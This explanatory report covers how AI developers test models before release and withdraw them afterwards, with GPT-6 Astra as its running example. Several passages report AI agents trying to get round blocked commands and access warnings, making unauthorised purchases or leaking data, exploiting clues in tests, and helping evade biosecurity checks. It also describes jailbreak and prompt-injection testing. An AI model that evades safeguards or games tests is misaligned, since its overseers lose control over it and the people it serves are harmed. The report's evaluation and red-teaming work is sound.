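# Testing AI systems before release and withdrawing them afterwards

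## What it means to test, release and withdraw an AI model

When an AI company finishes training a new model, it tests the model to help decide whether to release it for other people to use. Staff, and often outside specialists, give the model questions and tasks and record what it can do, how often it misbehaves and how it might affect the people who talk to it. These tests cover far fewer cases than real use does, so some failures are discovered only after release, when businesses and private users already rely on the model. The company may then have to withdraw it. A company that cannot easily withdraw a model needs to learn more from testing before releasing it.

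### Models, systems and the ways of undoing a release

A model is a neural network that a company has trained on data and stores as a very large file of numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text and produces text in reply, a few characters at a time. People almost always use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation, filters that block certain requests and answers, tools such as web search, a memory of earlier conversations, and an interface. For example, GPT-6 Astra is a model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, and ChatGPT is one of the systems that use it. OpenAI also runs the model inside its programming assistant Codex and behind an API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.

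How to read a test result depends on whether the model was tested by itself or with its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from both kinds of test. For many of its tests with harmful requests, OpenAI switched off the safeguards around the model to see how the model behaves by itself. An answer that fails such a test might still be stopped by a filter before it reaches a user. OpenAI tested answers to users under 18 with its protections for minors in place, so those scores hold only where the system knows or correctly guesses that the user is a minor.

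Undoing a release can also mean several things. In a rollback, the developer replaces a model or an update with an earlier version and keeps the service running. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. A withdrawal ends access to a released model, temporarily or permanently (EU law gives the word a narrower meaning). Retirement is the planned end of an old model, usually with notice and usually because a newer one has replaced it. These descriptions apply when the developer runs the model on computers it controls or whose operator it can instruct. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download, copy and run it. They can stop offering their own copy, but they cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

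### From the end of training to retirement

Astra's first months followed the usual order of events. A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text and other data (pre-training), then shapes its behaviour with examples, exercises and rewards (post-training). Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas to train Astra, its largest training run so far. The developer can change anything until training ends, but some changes cost far more than others. Changing the mix of pre-training data means repeating the most expensive part of the work. Post-training costs much less to redo, and OpenAI used it to add Astra's stricter rules for teenage users.

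The first people to use a new model are normally the developer's employees. OpenAI's staff were using Astra weeks before its launch. Internal use is already a deployment with its own risks, because staff let the model write code and operate computers. Astra is also very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, required safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists among them a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developer intends, which Astra had to pass before employees could use it. A period of restricted use followed. Automatic monitors watched the model whenever it used tools and alerted people who could stop a job, and OpenAI paused work that did not yet meet the new rules. Stopping at this stage causes little disruption because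 the only users are employees, and the company loses only their time.

Developers test a model while their own staff use it, and the tests draw on that use. In one simulation, OpenAI gave Astra more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its employees give Codex, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the results are bad, the developer can return the model to post-training, or leave the weights unchanged and strengthen the system around them. OpenAI did some of both with Astra. It trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's refusals, and built a monitoring system for outside customers, based on the one it had been using on its own staff.

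The next step was a staged release, in which a developer gives the model to a small group and gradually widens access. Axios reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Access, with paying customers and outside software developers to follow "in the coming days". Business customers and those on the more expensive Pro plans began to get access a day later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). During a limited release, the developer can still withdraw the model by sending a few messages to organisations it knows by name. A day gives it enough time to notice that a service has broken, but hardly enough to notice a harm that builds up over weeks of use.

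A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has considerable control over the model after general release. It can rewrite the instructions, tighten a filter or limit a tool within hours, without new training. OpenAI prepared for this by training Astra so that the company can make it refuse more readily for users it has flagged as high-risk. Changing the weights takes longer and effectively creates a new version, which needs its own tests. The developer cannot change what users have already done with the model's answers or the software that customers have adapted to the way it responds.

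Developers often release new versions of a model under the same name, so test results may not describe the version in use. OpenAI warns that the scores it publishes for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Even if the model stays the same, the system built around it can change. On 29 September, 26 days after the launch, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works all day unattended can fail in different ways from an assistant that answers when asked, even if their weights are identical. Developers also revise test results. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had set up the earlier run wrongly.

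At the end of the sequence stands retirement, for which the big developers have fixed procedures. OpenAI sorts the models in its API into active, deprecated (it has announced an end date, and the model still works) and shutdown. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds a "legacy" state for models that get no further updates and may soon receive an end date. The notice differs a good deal:

| | Minimum notice | Recent case |
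|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | GPT-5 (version of August 2025): notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT-Image-2: notice on 10 November 2026, shutdown on 10 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November 2026 |

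OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster where safety or legal compliance requires it, and it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It also lets some customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep an old model running past its shutdown date. Amazon and Google, which also sell access to Anthropic's models, set their own retirement schedules on their platforms. Customers' requests to a retired model fail, but Anthropic could reverse a retirement because it has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term. It hopes to offer them again some day.

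### Why testing a model differs from testing ordinary software

Although testing an AI model is only partly like testing other software, some long-established software testing practices carry over. OpenAI, for instance, checked Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, much as a programmer reruns old tests after changing a program.

An ordinary program usually accepts inputs of a known form. A payroll program, for example, takes hours, rates and tax codes, and a tester can sort the possible inputs into classes and try a few from each, especially extreme values. No one has such a list of classes for a language model, which accepts any text in any language, often with images and files. An earlier part of a conversation can also change what a later part means. When the model acts as an agent, its inputs include whatever its tools send back. According to OpenAI's *Predicting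 model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), one run of a coding agent can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of the files it is working on and temporary network faults.

The same prompt can also produce different outputs. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software running the model normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early in an answer can change the rest of it. Customers who build on a model have long been able to reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but Anthropic removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its API. Because of this randomness, a single good answer to a prompt is weak evidence that the model will always answer it well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the term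 elicitation probability for the chance that a model produces a given behaviour when it answers a fixed prompt once. The paper reports many prompts for which this chance was above zero but below 1%, including requests for dangerous instructions that the model nearly always refused.

If the elicitation probability is *p* and people send the prompt *k* times, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 0.5%, a tester who tries the prompt once has a 99.5% chance of seeing a good answer and may well mark the prompt as passed. If a thousand users send the same prompt, the chance that at least one of them gets a bad answer is more than 99%.

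For this reason, test results for models are statistics, even when they are described in software terms. In programming, a regression is a test that used to pass and now fails, and someone has to fix it. Programmers don't normally ask whether a regression is statistically significant, but the question makes sense for a model. When OpenAI tested Astra with combined text and images, it found that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on hateful content, and reported that this regression was not statistically significant.

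A more basic problem is that language models have no complete specification. Someone testing a payroll program can look up the correct tax. Developers of language models do write down how they want a model to behave, as OpenAI does in a long document called the Model Spec, but no document gives the right answer to every question a person might ask about an illness or a quarrel. In practice a grader, either a person or another model, judges the answers using a policy that may change. OpenAI advises readers not to compare Astra's scores directly with those in most earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and data have changed since then. The list of things that could go wrong is also open-ended. OpenAI points out that measuring a new kind of misbehaviour requires a new test, and that building the test requires already knowing what to look for.

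Some of these differences are a matter of degree. Large conventional programs also have more possible inputs than anyone can try, and programs that do several things at once can behave differently from one run to the next. But the makers of such a program can generally agree on when it has failed, whereas it is often disputed whether a language model has failed.

### How small the tests are

Jones and colleagues put the usual size of a test set at hundreds to thousands of prompts. The best public figure for actual use comes from the research in *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). Harvard University's account of that research (2025) puts ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 2.6 billion messages a day, or about 30,000 a second. A test set of a thousand prompts thus matches about a thirtieth of a second of use. Today's traffic is probably heavier. ChatGPT had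 over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion.

Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to one message in ten million. If it receives 2.6 billion messages a day, it will give about 260 dangerous answers daily. A test on a thousand typical messages would have a one in ten thousand chance of catching even one. A very large test, with a million messages, would still have only about a one in ten chance. OpenAI warns that a test of that size would probably miss such a failure.

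Numbers of this kind make the tests look worse than they are, because testers do not pick their prompts at random. OpenAI built the test conversations for Astra around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and a thousand such prompts can reveal more about known dangers than a million ordinary ones. As OpenAI itself says, the resulting error rates do not measure how often the failures will happen in normal use. A hand-picked set is also poor at finding problems that nobody anticipated. In a note it added to the system card six days after the launch, the company wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

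### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty is older than AI. David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Britain, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot yet tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers named this the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to remove it, and he advised people to favour technologies that they could still alter after wide adoption.

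Language models fit the description fairly well. In the weeks when only its employees were using Astra, OpenAI could have changed almost anything about the model but had not yet seen it used by hundreds of millions of people outside the company. The retirement schedules illustrate the power problem. OpenAI gives six months' notice because customers need time to judge a replacement, test their own software with it and switch.

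A model that runs on its developer's computers, though, is still easy to change after release. OpenAI can alter ChatGPT for everyone in an afternoon, while a car maker that discovers a fault has to reach every car. Monitoring and staged release let the developer gather information while it can still easily change the model. A developer that publishes the model's weights loses control of the copies on the day of release, before it has seen how the public uses the model.

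## Test suites, red teams and outside testers

Developers learn most of what they know about a model before release from their test suite, a collection of tests they run on every candidate model (a finished or nearly finished model that they may release). Some tests use the same questions for every model, while in others, people or other models try attacks and adjust them based on the tested model's responses. Developers also invite outside organisations to test a model, often for only a few days or weeks.

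### The steps of a test programme

Testers first choose which hazards to test for. OpenAI's test suite for GPT-6 Astra covers everyday risks, such as bad health advice and answers that encourage self-harm, as well as agents that ignore restrictions. The company's Preparedness Framework adds three areas where OpenAI fears severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

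Next the testers need prompts or tasks, some of which experts write. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplied 322 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, about problems in virology experiments. Other prompts come from real conversations or from models that generate attacks. To test an agent, testers build a working environment, such as a simulated office with email, a browser and sales software, and record what the model does.

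The testers also have to decide which filters are on, which tools and instructions the model gets, and how long it may reason before answering. In the simulated office, OpenAI counted outcomes that the user had not intended, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 18.8% without OpenAI's usual instructions about when to ask for approval and 8.0% with them. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%.

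Once the model has answered, a program can mark multiple-choice answers, but another model usually has to judge longer ones, and the marking can be biased. On OpenAI's health tests, longer answers tend to get higher marks because they have more chances to include something on the marking scheme. OpenAI therefore deducts points for length, which lowered GPT-5.5's score on a test for clinicians from 57.2 to 51.8. Tests can also contain clues to their answers. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, one variable's name included "single_true", and some early versions of the model inferred from it that only one of the five candidates was correct.

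Finally, the testers compare the results with the previous model's and, for the most dangerous capabilities, with a threshold. The table shows some of the comparisons for Astra. Two outside companies, Gray Swan and Irregular, ran the tests in the last two rows.

| Test | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks for high-risk biology, model alone | Attacks refused | 5.8% | 97.3% |
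| Known jailbreaks for cyberattacks, model alone | Attacks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Access warnings during office work, model alone | Runs in which the model tried to get round the warning | 64% | 19% |
| Malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads, with Astra's safeguards on | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

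A higher figure is better in the first two rows and worse in the next two. In the last row, a higher figure means the model is more capable, which helps people who defend computer systems but is also a reason for stronger safeguards.

### Thresholds

OpenAI based its threshold for the virology questions on human experts' scores. The 36 virologists who tried the questions averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of the others. Astra scored 55.8%.

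A test result can depend on how testers count refusals. In a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63.3% correctly, which is below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. But it had refused or only partly answered some questions. OpenAI counts these as correct to avoid underestimating the model's ability, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give the same answers a score of about 86%.

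OpenAI defines "High" biological capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Astra passed three of the four thresholds for this level. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and treats Astra as High as a precaution. Astra reached none of the thresholds for the next level, "Critical", which OpenAI set after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI says these thresholds are difficult to set.

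The Critical threshold for cyberattacks is described in words, without a score. A model meets it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. After its first tests of Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. It ran more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model does meet it.

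The evidence was mixed. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but experts found that the test copy lacked some of the real product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which required stronger safeguards.

### What a model can do and how it behaves

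Testers use test suites to find out whether a model can do something at all, and how it behaves when a user or a difficult task pushes it towards misbehaviour. These two questions need different set-ups.

When testers measure capability, they try to get the best performance they can from the model. They may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with requests the released version would refuse, and give it tools, time and several attempts. In the browser test, Astra could delegate work to up to 64 subordinate agents. OpenAI still treats its capability results as lower bounds, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might produce better ones.

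A capability score can also be too high if the model saw the test material during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time on these flaws, although the two tests count success slightly differently.

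Behavioural tests give the model an opportunity or a reason to misbehave. In one, OpenAI started each run just after a second model had blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, while Astra never did.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so testers also include harmless requests. SecureBio's BioTIER test contains biological questions that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of them and answered 95.3% of the harmless questions. SecureBio had already found in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness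 with BioTIER* that the models refusing dangerous questions most often also tended to answer fewer harmless ones.

### Challenging Prompts and ordinary use

OpenAI tests new models on "Challenging Prompts", a set of conversations built around its existing models' failures and modelled on difficult cases from its live service. It introduced the set because newer models were getting nearly perfect scores on its older tests. The new model answers without the surrounding safeguards, and a grader checks whether each answer breaks OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI also runs the set when it updates a model. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update to two smaller models, includes it.

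To turn a score on such a hand-picked set into a misbehaviour rate for ordinary use, a tester also needs to know how common hard prompts are and how often the model fails on other prompts. If a share *h* of prompts in ordinary use are hard, and the model fails on a fraction *f* of those and a fraction *e* of the others, the overall rate is *hf* + (1 − *h*)*e*.

A test made only of hard prompts can miss most of a model's failures. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is hard and the model fails on 10% of those, which causes one failure per 100,000 messages. If the model also fails on one in 50,000 of the other messages, those add about two failures per 100,000, and the test would miss all of them. To forecast how often a new model will fail in ordinary use, OpenAI has it answer past conversations that were not selected for difficulty.

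Choosing prompts that earlier models failed also makes a new model look better by comparison. For example, two equally good models might each fail on 1% of prompts, with unrelated failures. If a tester collects the prompts that the older model failed and gives them to both, the older model will score close to 0% and the newer one about 99%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is usually smaller.

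The jailbreak results in the table have this problem. OpenAI told attacker models to break its past models and says that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores are therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise the attacks. But these prompts also targeted the older models. The rise from 5.8% to 97.3% is good evidence that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but weaker evidence that it resists attacks designed for it.

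### Red teaming by people and by models

In red teaming, people or other models try to make a model fail. They can read each answer and adjust the next attempt, so they can find weaknesses that a fixed list of prompts would miss.

OpenAI automates much of this work with attackers such as GPT-Red, a model it also uses in training. When testing Astra, OpenAI looked especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without changes. Much of its internal red teaming was done with access to Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety policies, which outsiders cannot see. One part of the search used about 200,000 hours of computing on an A100 chip or its equivalent, not counting the attackers' own computing. Variations on old cyber jailbreaks produced no successful attacks on the benchmark. The search for new methods found jailbreaks that made Astra help with exploits,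 and OpenAI added protections against them.

OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations, which combined human experts with automated tools. They could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and they sent OpenAI records of their attacks so that it could reproduce them. A jailbreak counted as serious only if it unlocked forbidden requests, and OpenAI also checked how much the jailbreak weakened the model's ability to carry them out. None of the four found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

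A failed search of this kind proves little by itself. The outside organisations found nothing that qualified, but there were jailbreaks to find, since OpenAI's own search found new ones. Differences in timing and criteria may explain why the results differed. After release, many more people can attack the model, and they have more time.

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts against Astra would succeed. If every attempt were equally likely to work, that would be about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed about 45% of the time. The true figure for 100 attempts is probably lower, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts at the hardest may never succeed. Even so, a developer that reports that a search found no successful attacks should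 also report how many attempts it made and what the attackers could see.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

An outside test can lead a developer to change a model's safeguards before release, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

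SecureBio tested several variants of the same model. One had its biological filters off, so only the model's own refusals could stop a dangerous answer. Another, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had neither the filters nor the model's own biological safeguards. Others had the full safeguards OpenAI planned to use in production.

In one of its tests, SecureBio asks models to help evade a biosecurity check. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of these requests, even with their filters off. The first filter-free variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and then helped with the evasion. SecureBio considered this less directly risky, but pointed out that a user could apply the same help to dangerous material.

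The new model's railfree variant scored 69.8% on the task, slightly below the 72.8% scored by the railfree version of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But the new model was far more willing to help with the task. A tester who measured only capability would have concluded that it was slightly safer.

After the preliminary report, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test even with the filters off. The variants with full production safeguards had blocked every request from the start, so the public version would probably have stopped ordinary users even without the change. But SecureBio considers the model's own refusals important because users may get past filters with a jailbreak, and developers may switch filters off for trusted customers.

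With ordinary access to the finished product, SecureBio would have seen only blocked requests and could not have found the weakness. It also needed to start early enough for OpenAI to act. The updated configurations came a week after the preliminary findings, and SecureBio then had another week to test them.

Some of the results soon went out of date because OpenAI was still changing the model's safeguards. The 2.1% figure was correct on 30 October but did not describe the configuration that OpenAI supplied a week later. A change that corrects one behaviour can also affect others, so it is safest to repeat the other tests after each change, but an outside tester may not have time. A fix may also work only for the cases that testers reported, so a perfect score on the requests that exposed a weakness is less convincing than a perfect score on new ones.

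### Who gets access, and for how long

OpenAI keeps the weights of these models private, so outsiders can test a model before release or without its filters only if OpenAI gives them access. The time they get varies. SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with biological filtering off. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning at high speed on two of those days. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not complete its tests of how easily monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

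Access to older models also matters for outside testers. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5.

Outside testers have begun to write rules to protect their independence. SecureBio follows principles that build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of the methods. OpenAI could use the findings when it decided whether to release the model. SecureBio published its account on 2 December, 15 days after the release, too late for the first customers to read it before deciding whether to use the model.

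How much the public can check also depends on how fully developers report their own tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a checklist for biological and chemical tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. These reports are now more than a year old.

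### Government testing in the UK and the US

AISI, a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models directly. It contributed results on alignment and monitoring to GPT-6 Astra's system card. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports how OpenAI's models performed on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had not planted any weakness in the network for the models to find. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show what they can do without the public product's protections.

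GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Once a model succeeds every time, the success rate can no longer show whether its successor is better, so testers need a harder test or a different measure, such as time or cost. AISI published the results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

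Developers also have to keep replacing their tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new exploratory biology tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which appeared 11 weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra. In one test, OpenAI asked the model to predict whether each of 21 experiments would support a hypothesis. Seven academics provided the results, which were unpublished, so the model could not have learned them from published papers.

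According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models only to a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government who they were. It planned to make the models generally available within weeks.

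## Assessing effects on people before release

A test can show that a model gives a bad answer without showing whether the answer would harm anyone. For example, a wrong drug dose may do no harm if a pharmacist reads it and notices the error, but it may do serious harm if a parent follows it. To estimate effects on people, an assessor has to find out who will receive the model's output, in what circumstances, and what they are likely to do with it.

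### From an output to a harm

Suppose a public hospital receives 20,000 applications a year for 1,000 jobs, and its recruiters now read all of them. The hospital wants a model to rank the applications so that recruiters read only the top 4,000.

The assessor first lists the people whom the system will affect. If the system ranks job applicants, for example, only recruiters will use it, but the applicants have more to lose. Some groups need separate attention, such as people who have been out of work for more than a year because they were ill or caring for a relative. A model trained on past hiring decisions may rank them lower than other applicants who are equally qualified.

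The next step is to work out how the output reaches these people. No recruiter will see the bottom 16,000 applications, so nobody will notice if the model ranks a good candidate too low. If recruiters read every application and used the ranking only as advice, the risk would depend on how closely they followed it.

To estimate how likely the harm is, the assessor can give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the career gap. Suppose the test shows that the model would put 10% of the applicants with a gap in the top group, while a fair ranking would put 20% there. Recruiters would then read 100 of their applications instead of 200. Since the hospital hires one in four of the people whose applications it reads, about 25 people a year would miss out on a job because of the model.

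The assessor must also judge how severe the harm is. An applicant rejected by one hospital's hiring model can apply elsewhere, unless the other hospitals in the region use the same model and reject the same people. Statistics such as error rates measure harm only indirectly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes this point about face recognition, where a difference in accuracy between groups does not measure the distress of someone the system repeatedly fails to recognise.

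Finally, the assessor looks for ways to reduce the harm. The hospital could remove dates from applications and repeat the paired test. Recruiters could also read a random 800 of the 16,000 low-ranked applications. That would add a fifth to their reading and find only about one in 20 of the people the model had wrongly ranked low, but it would let the hospital estimate how many such people there were.

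### Three levels of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluations into three levels. The first is capability, which covers the model and technical parts such as its training data and filters. The paired applications test this level. The second is human interaction, which covers how people use a system and how it affects them. A test at this level might examine whether recruiters ever overrule the ranking. The third is systemic impact, which covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. In the hospital example, the ranking might shut people with career gaps out of hospital work across a region.

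The paper's example is misinformation. A capability test can show how often a model produces false statements. Whether people believe them depends on who reads them and whether the application labels them as AI output. The effect on public trust in the news depends partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts. Assessors can study the model, its readers and the effects on society at the same time.

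Google DeepMind researchers collected existing evaluations of generative AI in October 2023 and found that 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Google DeepMind, 2023). In 2025, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues still considered the available methods insufficient for judging how AI performs in real use (*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*).

At the capability level, developers and government testers have since built much more realistic tests, such as the simulated office and company network they used to test OpenAI's recent models. At the human level, researchers have run randomised trials with hundreds of participants. At the systemic level, much of the new work describes AI that people already use. Examples include the research on ChatGPT's traffic and a register of the Canadian government's AI systems. Experiments are harder at this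 level because researchers would have to give a system to some institutions or towns and withhold it from others.

### Can a model help beginners do laboratory work?

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a real laboratory with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who all had little laboratory experience. The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. Participants received safety training and a lesson in using language models,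 but no instruction in the laboratory methods.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together represent producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no models (6.6%). In one of the tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

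The trial had only nine successes on its main measure, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It is better evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one. In the transcripts, the models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain why they did not help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

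Beginners gained much more from models in a study of biology problems solved on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Some problems allowed up to 13 hours of work. The two findings are compatible, since a beginner who gets a correct answer on screen still has to carry out the work by hand and notice when it goes wrong. A high score on written virology questions, like Astra's, can therefore overstate how much a model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

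The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Today's models are much more capable, so the trial's 5.2% figure is a poor forecast for them. Such trials are slow compared with the pace of releases. This one's results appeared six months after the laboratory work ended.

### Chatbot use and emotional dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied slower effects. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining one of three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (free choice, set personal topics or set impersonal topics). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive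 use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it, including distress at being separated from it.

For the same amount of daily use, people who talked to either voice ended the month less emotionally dependent than those who typed. This advantage shrank as people used the chatbot more. In every group, heavier users tended to end the month lonelier, more dependent and seeing less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for users' starting levels.

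The trial gives good evidence about voice and text because the researchers assigned them at random. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial cannot show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Someone having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more. A later trial could test this by randomly assigning people different daily limits. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and the researchers say that holidays or the season might explain it.

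A developer could not use this result to judge a chatbot for teenagers. The participants' average age was 40, and they averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The model also changed soon afterwards, when OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users and then had to roll it back. Dependence also matters when a developer retires a model, since people can become attached to it.

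### Assessments that the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. The duty falls on these organisations, known as deployers, not on the developer that releases the model. It applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, which include education, healthcare and housing, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that the duty also applies to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The campaign group Liberties notes that high-risk uses include ranking job applicants. A hospital that uses a model to rank job applicants would therefore need an assessment, but a supermarket using the same model for hiring would not.

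The text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page requires the deployer to describe six things, which broadly match the steps in the hospital example. These are how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to a supervisory authority and update them when circumstances change. But the article does not stop a hospital from going ahead after describing a serious risk.

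The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that this gives companies a reason to bring systems to market before the deadline.

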